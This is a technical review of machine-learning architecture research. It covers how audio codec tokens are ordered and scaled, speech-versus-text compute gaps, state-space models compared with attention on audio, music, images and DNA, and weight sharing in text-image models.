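An audio codec represents each short slice of sound, or frame, with several codes, each from a separate codebook. The first code is the entry nearest to the frame's compressed vector. The second encodes the error left by the first, the third encodes the error that still remains, and so on. This method is called residual vector quantization.

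Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, used a codec called EnCodec for MusicGen, which generates music from text descriptions. Their version produces 50 frames a second with four codes each, so one minute of music takes

$$50\times4\times60=12{,}000\text{ tokens}$$

At 32,000 samples a second, a raw recording is 160 times as long as a sequence of 200 codes a second. The Descript Audio Codec uses 86 frames a second with nine codes each, so a minute of audio would need about 46,000 codes.

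Speech takes many more tokens than its transcript, even after compression. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people speak about three words, or four text tokens, a second. A minute of speech is therefore 240 tokens as text and 12,000 as audio at MusicGen's rate. The extra tokens encode the voice, the timing and the background noise.

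OpenAI's Jukebox (2020), an early system of this kind, encoded music as several streams of codes and generated them with sparse transformers, according to Copet and colleagues. MusicGen uses a single GPT-style model instead, so its developers had to choose the order in which it predicts the codes.

### Four codes for every frame

The simplest approach is to predict one code at a time, which takes 6,000 steps for 30 seconds of music. Predicting all four codes of a frame at once takes only 1,500 steps, but the model then predicts each code without conditioning on the other three. The second code corrects the error left by the first, so predicting both at once can pair a first code with the correction for a different one.

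MusicGen delays each codebook by one step more than the one before:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| Second code | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
| Third code | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
| Fourth code | – | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |

By the time the model predicts a frame's second code, the first is already part of its input. The model still takes about 1,500 steps in total. The delay only partly removes the approximation, because the model still predicts four codes independently at each step, but those codes now belong to four different frames.

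Copet and colleagues used the same 300-million-parameter transformer to compare six orders. The table gives the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the audio counterpart of FID, and listeners' ratings of overall quality out of 100.

| Order | Steps for 30 seconds | FAD (lower is better) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code at a time | 6,000 | 0.86 | 79.7 |
| Delayed, as above | 1,500 | 0.96 | 79.7 |
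| First code, then the other three together | 3,000 | 1.32 | 78.6 |
| Other three codes together, one step late | 1,500 | 1.51 | 79.1 |
| First code for the whole clip, then the rest | 3,000 | 1.98 | 74.4 |
| All four at once | 1,500 | 2.58 | 72.2 |

Delaying the codes raised the rating by 7.5 points over predicting them all at once, with the same number of steps. The ratings' margins of error are about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so this gain is clear, but the four best orders are too close to rank. Enlarging the delayed model to 1.5 billion parameters raised the rating by only 3.6 points, and enlarging it again to 3.3 billion lowered it by 2.7. On FAD, the small model that predicted one code at a time scored the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter model with delayed codes.

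*Stack-and-Delay* (Le Lan, Kant and colleagues, 2023) later introduced an order for generating codes that is four times as fast as generating them one at a time, with almost the same quality. Listeners preferred the resulting music to the competing model's slightly more than half the time.

### Does the gain come from the architecture or the tokens?

MusicGen's transformer uses LayerNorm, a ReLU feed-forward layer and sine-and-cosine positions, all of which were already common in 2019. Its results therefore don't come from RMSNorm, SwiGLU or RoPE.

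Copet and colleagues also replaced EnCodec with the Descript codec and kept the rest of the design. On their own test music, the 300-million-parameter model's FAD worsened from 0.67 to 3.45. On the public benchmark MusicCaps, the Descript codec had the better FAD (4.46 against 5.26) but the lower listener rating (83.3 against 84.7). Listeners rated a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the Descript codec no higher than the 300-million-parameter model with EnCodec. The codecs differ in frame rate, number of codebooks and training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

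For speech, the choice of codes affects what a model learns. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models called SODA using Mimi, a codec that produces 12.5 frames a second. The first code in each frame mainly captures what someone is saying, and the others capture how it sounds. The researchers trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens each. The version with only the first code favored a real spoken word over an invented one 72.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the version with up to eight codes and 50% for guessing. The second version scored higher on acoustic features such as the speaker's voice, at 70.1% compared with 67.3%. Part of its loss in language ability may come from training on less speech, because with eight codes per frame, 30 billion tokens cover only an eighth as many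 hours.

However, using fewer tokens can also make a speech model improve more slowly. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, merged common sequences of speech codes into single tokens, which shortened their data by 42%. Scores on grammar and story comprehension then improved more slowly with compute, and scores on the hardest story test did not visibly improve. Measuring only the loss would have missed this, because loss improved with compute about as well as before.

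Grouping tokens inside the network has worked better. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) describes a model that combines speech tokens into longer patches before the main transformer processes them. On a spoken version of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the model beat its baseline by 0.8 points at 420 million parameters and by 3.7 at 1.8 billion. On the written version, the larger model led by only 0.6. The change helps speech more than text, probably because speech has more redundant tokens to combine.

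Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a larger system built on the same idea. Its codec produces 25 frames a second, and the model uses eight codes from each, or 12,000 tokens a minute. A small transformer merges each patch of four frames into one vector, so the main language model handles 375 positions a minute. Another small transformer writes out the codes with delays modelled on MusicGen's, so it needs 11 steps per patch instead of 32. After pretraining on more than 100 million hours of audio, the model answered 69.1% of spoken exam questions correctly in speech, close to its 72.5% on the same questions in writing. The system shows that developers have adopted patches and delays, but its results don't show how much either one contributes, because Xiaomi compares it with other companies' finished models, which differ in data and size as well as design.

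### Language-model parts in audio models

RoPE has been tested directly on music at least once. *MuseControlLite* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added melody control to Stable Audio Open, a diffusion transformer that generates music from text, by training small extra attention layers that take a given melody as input. Using RoPE in these layers raised the accuracy with which the generated music followed the melody from 10.7% to 58.6%, though the music matched the text description slightly less well.

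The gain is so large because the version without RoPE had no position encoding in those layers. Attention could find the right note in the melody but could not reliably match it to the right time. The experiment shows that the layers need position information, but a simpler encoding might have worked just as well. Tsai and colleagues also rotated the values, which standard RoPE leaves unchanged.

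In their abstract, they attribute a much smaller rise to RoPE, from 56.6% to 61.1%, but the 56.6% appears to come from a rival method, ControlNet, rather than from their own model without RoPE. The way they represented the melody also affected accuracy, which reached 64.5% after about a quarter of the training when they extracted the melody separately from the left and right channels.

The audio papers here adopt RMSNorm, SwiGLU and QK-norm without ablating them. Manakul and colleagues used the design of the language model Qwen3, including QK-norm for stability, and list architectural changes among the choices they did not explore. In *LAION-Audio-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) built an audio encoder with RoPE, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and LayerScale. Their largest model averaged 53.6% on 30 audio tasks, compared with 44.1% for a similar kind of model with 2.5 times as many parameters.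 But they had also collected 365 million pairs of recordings and captions, so the result is little evidence that any particular component helped. It does show that SwiGLU and LayerScale, which interfered with each other in ViT-5, can both be used in a strong audio model. The speech tests of DyT and Derf compared them only with the model's usual normalization, so they don't show whether RMSNorm helps.

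Applying the same transformer block repeatedly may work better for speech than for text. The Universal Transformer, which does this, did clearly worse than the baseline on text when Narang and colleagues re-tested it in 2021. *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) applies four shared blocks 12 times to recognize speech, and reports that the largest version is competitive with an ordinary 48-block encoder.

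### The Conformer: adding convolution to attention

Speech researchers have also made their own changes to the architecture. The best known is the Conformer, which Gulati and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a convolution over neighbouring frames to each block to pick up local detail, while attention can connect sounds that are seconds apart. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the Conformer got 2.1% of words wrong in clean recordings and 4.3% in harder ones, compared with 2.4% and 5.6% for an earlier transformer recognizer. The Conformer also split the feed-forward layer in two, among other changes, so convolution accounts for only part of the gain.

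*Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* later tested RoPE in the Conformer too, and reported fewer recognition errors than with the Conformer's own relative position encoding. This is a fairer test of RoPE than MuseControlLite's, because the baseline already had position information.

On text, the evidence for convolution is mixed. Dynamic convolution did badly in the 2021 re-test, but it replaced attention, whereas the Conformer uses both. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) is a closer comparison because it also keeps attention. It used an automated search to find a better language model. The resulting model applied short convolutions to the queries, keys and values, and it trained with less compute than a standard transformer. It also squared the output of the ReLU, so again only part of the gain comes from convolution.

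Speech recognizers can do well without convolution inside their blocks. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used plain transformers for recognition and translation in 150 languages, with convolutions only at the input to shorten the sequence. The models had 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters and were trained on up to 360,000 hours of speech. The largest equalled or beat Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, on three of four tests. The researchers did not train a Conformer for comparison, so convolution inside the blocks might still have helped.

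### How recognizers and acoustic models scale

The OWLS models also provide a scaling law for recognition errors. For each language, the word error rate follows

$$\text{WER}(N)=\beta N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is negative. The fits explain about 95% of the variation between model sizes. Across six English tests, the average error rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% between 0.25 billion and 9 billion parameters, which implies an exponent of about −0.18. But the last part of that range, from 2 billion to 9 billion, brought a reduction of only 11.3%, equivalent to an exponent of −0.08. The formula has no term for errors that no model could avoid, so it probably overestimates what still larger models would gain. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the 18-billion-parameter model was no better than the one with 9 billion.

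Adding more data helped less reliably. When the researchers added more speech from the same sources, results for several languages soon stopped improving, and improved again only with speech from a new source.

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained transformers and LSTMs on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands, without transcripts. The models learned to predict upcoming frames of a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.197 for the transformers and 0.167 for the LSTMs, so halving it would take 34 times as much compute with a transformer and 64 times with an LSTM.

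Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale on text, as it does on speech. Their exponents aren't comparable with those for speech, because Droppo and Elibol measured the average size of the prediction error rather than a loss in nats. On speech, the LSTM was better at small sizes, so a researcher who had tested only small models would have concluded that the transformer did not carry over.

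Droppo and Elibol also report much smaller exponents for model size (0.016) and data (0.019). These seem to describe the whole loss, most of which is irreducible, so they shouldn't be compared with the compute exponents.

### How much more compute does spoken language need?

Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 GPT-style models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, to estimate how much it would take for a model to learn English from speech alone as well as language models learn it from text. Their tokenizer kept mostly the phonetic content, at 25 codes a second. The loss followed the usual formula for model size $N$ and amount of data $D$, $E+A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}$, with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.24$. For text, they cite 0.35 for both. These fits imply that the best model size and amount of data grow at nearly the same rate, as they do for text, but that halving the reducible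 loss would take about 290 times as much compute for speech, compared with 53 times for text.

They then compared test scores with those of Pythia, a family of text models. Each score followed a power law $C^{\gamma}$ before it levelled off:

| Test | $\gamma$ for text | $\gamma$ for speech | Speech equivalent of 10 times more text compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | About 1,400 times more |
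| Staying on topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | About 36 times more |
| Choosing a story's ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | About 500 times more |

The last column is $10^{\gamma_{\text{text}}/\gamma_{\text{speech}}}$. Cuervo and Marxer conclude that speech models need up to three orders of magnitude more compute than text models for equal performance. Under their power laws, however, the ratio varies with the amount of compute. Matching the improvement in grammar from a hundredfold increase in text compute would take a two-million-fold increase for speech.

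The true gap may also be smaller or larger than the measured one. Ramapuram and colleagues point out that Cuervo and Marxer kept the same training settings at every compute budget, which could have made some of the speech models worse and exaggerated the gap. Cuervo and Marxer think that better-balanced text models would widen it. The speech models also used the Llama design and Pythia did not, so the models differ in architecture as well as data.

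### Mixing speech with text

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, used less compute by starting from trained language models and continuing training on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. At a budget of $2\times10^{20}$ operations, their best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens, whereas Cuervo and Marxer's law would have recommended 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens. But a larger starting model also brings more knowledge of language, and the budget excludes the compute used for its original training. The result is therefore a guide to using existing language models rather than a scaling law for speech.

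They also found that a better text model doesn't always make a better speech model. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, beats the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on standard text tests, but after speech training, even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better than SmolLM2. The families differ in training data as well as architecture, so the reversal can't be attributed to a particular part of the architecture.

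Manakul and colleagues trained 64 SODA models from scratch to find the best balance of model size and data. They used eight codes per frame, or 100 tokens a second, mixed with text. With compute $C$, the best model size $N$ grew as $C^{0.367}$ and the best amount of data $D$ as $C^{0.579}$. Since $C$ is about $6ND$, the exponents should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.946, which gives some idea of the error. Even so, data should clearly grow faster than the model. The best ratio rises from about 13 tokens per parameter at $10^{20}$ operations to 58 at $10^{23}$.

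They also disagree with Maimon and colleagues about whether to start from a language model. After 500 billion tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch got 7.0% of words wrong when transcribing speech, while one that started from Qwen3 got 17.3% wrong. The Qwen3 version kept an advantage in knowledge of text. Maimon and colleagues trained on at most about 20 billion tokens and tested mainly grammar and stories, where starting from a language model helps more.

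Ramapuram and colleagues found the opposite trend in diffusion models trained on spectrogram frames, with no codec and no text. The ideal number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew. At large budgets, a wide range of model sizes gave nearly the same loss. They also trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced expressive speech with several speakers in several languages, but it could not keep a long conversation coherent. They conclude that scaling speech-only models further is impractical without a better way to represent speech or a better training method, and that the alternative is to add text.

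## Do replacements for attention work better outside text?

The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length, so replacements that need less should be more attractive for recordings and genomes, which can run to far more tokens than most documents. The main candidates are convolutions and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the sequence.

### How a state-space model works

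A state-space model reads tokens in order and keeps a state $h$, a list of numbers whose length never changes. At step $t$ it updates the state with the input $x_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

$\bar A$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar B$ how much of the new token enters, and $C$ what the layer reads out. In earlier versions these stayed the same at every step, so the model couldn't choose which tokens to remember. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the current token. Their layer computes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from each input. The matrix $A$ stays fixed after training, but $\bar A=\exp(\Delta A)$ changes along with $\Delta$. They call this selection. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the update becomes

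$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from $x_t$. If the state is 5 and the input is 1, a gate of 0.1 gives a new state of 4.6 and a gate of 0.9 gives 1.4. The model can therefore ignore a token or let it overwrite most of the memory.

Mamba does the same amount of work at each step, so its total computation grows only linearly with the length of the sequence. It also keeps a state of fixed size, while attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. In Gu and Dao's standard design, two Mamba blocks replace one transformer layer, and their combined state is as large as the keys and values of 32 tokens. After 2,048 tokens, the attention layer stores 64 times as much as the two Mamba blocks. But a fixed-size state has to compress the past, so it can lose details that attention could look up exactly.

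Selection makes a large difference on text. In a language model with about 350 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 10.93 to 8.71, a drop of 0.23 nats in the loss. Mamba matched a transformer with RoPE, SwiGLU and RMSNorm at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters when both used the same improved training recipe. Hybrids that mix some attention layers with state-space layers, as Jamba did early on, are common among language models in 2026. Gu and Dao's results gave little reason to expect this, because adding attention layers to Mamba improved the loss only slightly at the sizes they tested.

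### Raw audio and music

Selection made Mamba worse on raw audio. Gu and Dao trained small models on four hours of piano recordings, at 16,000 samples a second, and the version without selection did clearly better. They suggest that a fixed update suits a waveform because it is smooth and evenly sampled, whereas words vary in importance. Most of the difference disappeared when they used selection only in the inner layers, after the outer layers had compressed the waveform. The effect of selection may therefore depend less on whether the data are sound or text than on whether a layer receives raw or compressed samples.

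Two studies of music generation used codec tokens, a compressed form of audio. One of them, *Exploring State-Space-Model based Language Model in Music Generation* (Lee, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), compared a transformer with SiMBA, which combines Mamba layers with feed-forward layers. Both models trained on a single graphics processor for 85,000 steps and, to save compute, predicted only the first of the nine codes in each frame. SiMBA was generally ahead for the first 40,000 steps. By the end, its music still matched the text descriptions better, but the transformer had a slightly better Fréchet audio distance, a measure of sound quality.

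The same group then ran a larger comparison on 457 hours of openly licensed music. In *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling*, Lee, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained four models for 20,000 steps and generated ten-second clips. In the table, FD measures how closely the clips as a set resemble real music, KL compares the tags that a classifier gives to generated and real clips, and CLAP measures how well the clips match the text. With a prefix, the text is placed before the audio tokens, while with cross-attention, the model accesses the text through separate layers.

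| Model | Text enters by | Parameters | FD (lower is better) | KL (lower is better) | CLAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers only | Prefix | 357M | 107.0 | 1.88 | 0.145 |
| SiMBA | Prefix | 281M | 102.7 | 1.51 | 0.178 |
| SiMBA | Cross-attention | 381M | 118.4 | 1.30 | 0.124 |
| Transformer | Cross-attention | 306M | 99.3 | 3.11 | 0.115 |
| Real music, first code only | – | – | 59.3 | 1.50 | 0.195 |

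The fairest comparison is between the two models with cross-attention, and the results are mixed. The transformer has the better FD, while SiMBA has a much better KL and a slightly better CLAP score. The prefix improved SiMBA's FD and CLAP scores, but the researchers didn't train a transformer with a prefix, so their best model's lead may come partly from how it receives the text.

SiMBA with a prefix led the transformer on all three measures after 100,000 steps, with a second model filling in the missing codes. Listeners rated the consistency of its music 3.37 out of 5, against 2.40 for the transformer. The transformer reached 2.92 only after 400,000 steps, while SiMBA had 2.98 after 50,000, so SiMBA appears to have needed about an eighth as many steps to reach a similar rating.

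That saving may partly reflect a poorly tuned transformer, since Lee and colleagues used one learning rate for every model and report no search for a better one. The metrics are also unreliable. When they cut SiMBA from 24 blocks to 6, its FD improved from 85.2 to 82.0, but listeners' overall rating fell from 3.61 to 2.37. It is also unclear whether the advantage would last with more training and data, because nobody has trained SiMBA for as long on as much music as MusicGen's smallest model. That model, a transformer of about the same size, trained on some 20,000 hours of music for up to a million steps, and listeners rated its consistency at 3.73.

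### Animal sounds

A Mamba model and a transformer performed about equally well on recordings of wildlife. Tang and Baskiyar (2025), in *State Space Models for Bioacoustics*, trained a model called BioMamba to predict hidden stretches of sound, then compared it with AVES, a published transformer trained in a similar way. Each model did better on five of the ten tasks. AVES was better at four of the five classification tasks, with an average accuracy of 79.0% against 76.4%. BioMamba was better at four of the five detection tasks, but the averages were nearly identical, at 0.415 and 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1.

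Neither model had a clear advantage in tuning. Tang and Baskiyar trained BioMamba for the same number of steps as AVES and chose most of its settings to match those of AVES, so a search for better settings might improve it. They used AVES as its developer released it, and they do not report repeating any training runs.

AVES needed about 40% more memory, which was the clearest difference between the two models. The gap did not widen much on longer recordings, because modern attention software avoids storing the full table of scores. Memory use grew almost linearly for both models up to 1,000 seconds of sound. The amount of arithmetic in attention still grows quadratically with the length of the recording, but memory use is now a weaker argument for replacing it.

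### Why written music kept some attention

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Diffusion-based Symbolic Music Generation with Structured State Space Models* that replacing attention entirely in models of written music could lose local details of melody and harmony, because a compressed state might blur individual notes. Their model, SMDIM, learns to restore hidden note tokens. Each block has a Mamba layer, then a feed-forward layer, then one attention layer.

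Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this design against several alternatives in *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation*. The scores measure how much seven properties of the generated music, such as pitch range and the time between notes, overlap with those of real music. A perfect overlap is 1, and real music scores about 0.9.

| Block | Classical piano | Chinese pop | Traditional Chinese |
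|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba only | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.819 |
| Transformer only | 0.819 | 0.264 | 0.821 |
| Hybrid, attention first | 0.833 | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| Hybrid, two attention layers | 0.822 | 0.679 | 0.853 |
| SMDIM's hybrid | 0.850 | 0.885 | 0.854 |

The classical results support the argument about local detail. The Mamba-only model matched the pitch range of real music well (0.856) but not the time between notes (0.151), where the transformer scored 0.911. On pop music, however, the transformer scored 0.103 for the time between notes, which should have been its strength. Adding a second attention layer to SMDIM lowered the same score from 0.862 to 0.008. A drop that large from one extra layer looks more like a failed training run than a property of attention. Xu and colleagues don't report separate tuning for the alternatives.

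Listeners rated SMDIM about the same as earlier systems. Fifteen people with musical training gave its melodies 7.90 out of 10 and Music Transformer's 7.87. They slightly preferred Music Transformer's rhythm, by 7.37 to 7.30. A hybrid like SMDIM is a reasonable choice for written music, but these ratings don't show that it sounds better.

### Do images need a state-space layer?

Vision Mamba and VMamba applied Mamba to images by treating patches as a sequence. Vision Mamba's advantage over a vision transformer of similar size depended heavily on the use of an older transformer recipe. Vision Mamba reached 80.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 79.8% for DeiT-S, but DeiT-III had already raised a transformer of that size to about 81.4% in 2022, mostly through better training.

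In *MambaOut*, Yu and Wang (2024) asked whether the state-space layer helped at all. They argue that Mamba suits tasks with long sequences and a causal order, and that image classification has neither. A classifier can process the whole image at once, and making it process the image in one direction lowers accuracy, as the experiments with causal masks also showed.

To decide what counts as long, they compared the two parts of a transformer block's cost. For $L$ tokens and vectors of length $D$, the block takes about

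$$24D^2L+4DL^2$$

operations. The second term, which comes from comparing tokens, is larger only when $L>6D$. For a small vision transformer with $D=384$, the threshold is 2,304 tokens. An ImageNet picture has 196, so comparing them adds only about 9% to the rest of the cost. Images for object detection and segmentation have about 4,000 tokens, which makes them long for a small model.

By this measure, the sequences in several of the music experiments were not long either. A 30-second clip in Lee and colleagues' studies has about 2,600 tokens, and the threshold for their models was 6,144. Xu and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own block, which works out to more than 4,600 tokens, but they trained on sequences of 2,048. Attention did not yet account for most of the computation at these lengths, so any advantage has to come mainly from how well the models learn.

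Yu and Wang then built a network from Mamba's block without its state-space layer. For an input $X$, the block computes

$$Y=\big(\text{Mixer}(XW_1)\odot\sigma(XW_2)\big)W_3+X$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function. In Mamba, the mixer is a convolution followed by a state-space layer. In MambaOut it is only a convolution, covering 7×7 positions. The small version classified 84.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.5% for VMamba and 83.7% for LocalVMamba, a related design. A much smaller version reached 78.9%, against 76.1% for a Vision Mamba of the same size. The project's code page, *In memory of Kobe Bryant* (2024), adds a model that reached 80.0% with 41% of the parameters of the older small vision transformer, though this is still below DeiT-III.

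These results show that a good classifier doesn't need a state-space layer, but not that the layer is harmful. Yu and Wang compared MambaOut with other groups' published results and did not test it with the layer put back. MambaOut also differs from Vision Mamba in using wide convolutions and shrinking the image in stages.

In object detection, VMamba outscored MambaOut, with 46.5 against 45.1 on the standard precision measure at the smallest size. Yu and Wang take this as support for using state-space layers on long sequences. But FocalNet, a convolutional network without state-space layers, scored 46.1, and TransNeXt, which combines convolution with attention, scored 49.9. In segmentation, the original VMamba and MambaOut were within half a point of each other at all three sizes. The best results at these sequence lengths came from networks that kept attention.

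### DNA read one letter at a time

DNA offers the strongest evidence for replacing attention. HyenaDNA uses long convolutions, whose filters can span the whole sequence, and gates that depend on the input. *CodonMoE* (2025) reports that HyenaDNA handles up to a million letters at once, 500 times more than earlier models with full attention, and trains up to 160 times faster than a transformer. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes its accuracy as state of the art on 23 tasks, while *Transformer models in genomics* calls the model competitive with two leading transformers on several benchmarks, despite having far fewer parameters.

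Gu and Dao's experiment on the human genome is fairer than most of the comparisons above, because they tried four learning rates for each design. They trained Mamba, HyenaDNA and a transformer with RoPE on 10 billion letters of DNA, in sequences of 1,024. The largest versions of HyenaDNA and the transformer had about 40 million parameters, and judging by the curves, Mamba could match them with a quarter to a third as many. Mamba was also ahead at the learning rate that worked best for the other two. Its own best rate was the highest they tried, so its true lead may be larger.

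Mamba only matched the transformer on text, but it beat the transformer on DNA. The DNA sequences were short, so Mamba's lead can't come from a longer memory. The lead may not hold for larger models, however, since the ones tested were tiny by the standards of language models.

Mamba's predictions kept improving as sequences grew to a million DNA letters, while HyenaDNA's got worse. Gu and Dao then tested whether models with 1.4 million parameters could tell five species of great ape apart, where guessing gives 20%. Mamba's accuracy rose from 31% with 1,024 letters to 72% with a million, compared with 55% for HyenaDNA at the longer length. Gu and Dao trained no transformer on these sequences because attention would have required too much computation.

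Evo is a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. It combines mostly Hyena layers with a few attention layers that help it use context. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that Evo trained on 300 billion letters, mostly from microbes, and processed up to 131,072 at once. It also reports that Evo scaled far better with sequence length than transformers. This refers to the computation required, which grew almost linearly for Evo.

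In *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues trained about 300 models, smaller than Evo and of four designs, on single letters of DNA. The transformer made the worst predictions at every compute budget. This is good evidence for single letters, but many DNA transformers group several letters into each token, which shortens the sequence and puts more information in each token. The gap might be smaller if each design used the tokens that suit it best.

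Mamba, a design made for text, also needs some adaptation for DNA. It reads in one direction, whereas DNA carries information on both strands and on both sides of any position. Caduceus therefore runs Mamba over both strands. *The DNA dialect* describes Caduceus as often among the top performers on benchmarks, although it has fewer than 10 million parameters. The same review lists Evo 2 and HybriDNA as further hybrids, so even on DNA, several prominent models have kept some attention.

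### Does scale remove the differences?

Some researchers argue that, with enough data and compute, the choice of design hardly matters. The best-known evidence is *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), in which Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, with compute budgets that varied by a factor of 275. The loss fell as a power of compute. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched vision transformers with similar compute budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy. The transformer figures came from earlier publications, so the study doesn't compare the two designs under the same training recipe.

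The results that Yu and Wang collected allow a similar check at smaller scale. ConvNeXt uses convolution, Swin uses attention within small windows, and a later version of VMamba uses state-space layers. At each size, the three have almost the same parameter count and compute requirements. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst of the three.

| Task | Classifier size | ConvNeXt | Swin | VMamba | Gap |
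|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 30M | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 1.2 |
| | 50M | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 0.6 |
| | 89M | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 0.4 |
| Detection | 30M | 44.2 | 42.7 | 47.4 | 4.7 |
| | 50M | 45.4 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 3.9 |
| | 89M | 47.0 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 2.3 |
| Segmentation | 30M | 46.0 | 44.4 | 48.3 | 3.9 |
| | 50M | 48.7 | 47.6 | 50.6 | 3.0 |
| | 89M | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 2.9 |

As the networks grow, the gap shrinks to almost nothing in classification, but most of it remains in segmentation. Measuring only ImageNet accuracy could therefore miss differences between the designs on other tasks. VMamba is the newest of the three, so part of its lead may come from better training.

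In a more closely matched pair of models, attention's advantage did not shrink as the models grew, even in classification. ConvFormer uses only convolution, and CAFormer, from the same researchers, replaces some of it with attention. Attention added 0.6 points of accuracy at about 27 million parameters, 0.4 at 40 million and 0.7 at 57 million.

On other data, some differences between designs have grown with scale, such as the transformer's lead over the LSTM on text and speech. The gap between two designs closes only if their losses approach the same limit or if the one that starts behind improves faster. Researchers have to measure whether this happens for each pair of designs and each kind of data.

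## What changes when one model handles text and images together?

When one model handles both text and images, its designers have to decide which weights the two should share. Separating some of the weights usually helps, but researchers disagree about whether to do it with a fixed rule or a learned router.

### How much to share

Meta's Chameleon (2024) uses one transformer, with all its weights shared between text and images. It turns each image into 1,024 codes from a fixed list, puts them in the same sequence as the text tokens, and predicts the next code or token. Transfusion, a related design, also shares the main weights but trains the model to remove noise from images, as a diffusion transformer does, while predicting text one token at a time.

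A second design uses the same attention layers for text and images but gives each its own feed-forward layers. Each token goes through only the feed-forward layers for its own type, so the amount of arithmetic is the same as with shared layers, but the model has more weights to store.

Mixture-of-Transformers separates the attention matrices and the normalization as well. If $m_i$ is the type of token $i$, then

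$$q_i=x_iW_Q^{m_i},\qquad k_i=x_iW_K^{m_i},\qquad v_i=x_iW_V^{m_i}$$

Attention compares queries and keys across the whole sequence, so the model can still use information from an image when it processes a word, even though text and images use separate weights.

In a mixture of experts, a small learned router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The router can learn to separate text from images without being programmed to. *MoMa* (2024) adds experts for each type of data to Chameleon's design.

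### Do parts from language models help?

Mixing text and images made Chameleon's training unstable. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that a version without QK-norm diverged after about 20% of training. The paper calls QK-norm and z-loss, a penalty on very large output scores, requirements for this type of model and "not generic transformer tricks". That claim is too strong for QK-norm, which also stabilized transformers trained only on images. Mixing the two kinds of data may still make instability more common.

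In *GRR-CoCa*, Patock, Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested three other parts together. They put GEGLU, RMSNorm and RoPE in the image encoder of CoCa, a model that matches images with captions and also writes captions. The baseline had the older image encoder but the same modern text layers, and the two models had almost the same number of parameters. On 11 million image-caption pairs, the new encoder lowered the matching loss by 27% and caption perplexity by 3.7%, or about 0.04 nats. Because all three parts changed at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped, though judging by ViT-5's parts lists, it was probably not RMSNorm.

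### Separating all the weights

*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested its design with Chameleon's data and training task, at sizes from 37 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest model needed 55.8% of the training compute to match a fully shared model's held-out losses, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8. That may be an underestimate, because the new model was partway through training while the shared model had finished, and the learning rate is usually lower by the end.

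The new model sped up training more for images than for text. It reached the shared model's final training loss in 35% of the steps for images and 55% to 66% for text. In actual time, it took 47% as long as the shared model to reach the same image quality and 76% as long to reach the same text quality.

When Liang and colleagues switched to Transfusion's training task, the gain on text shrank to little or nothing, but images still needed only about 30% of the steps. The researchers suggest that giving images a separate training task already relieves most of the conflict in the shared model. If so, the benefit to text depends on how the model learns images, even when the text and its training task stay the same.

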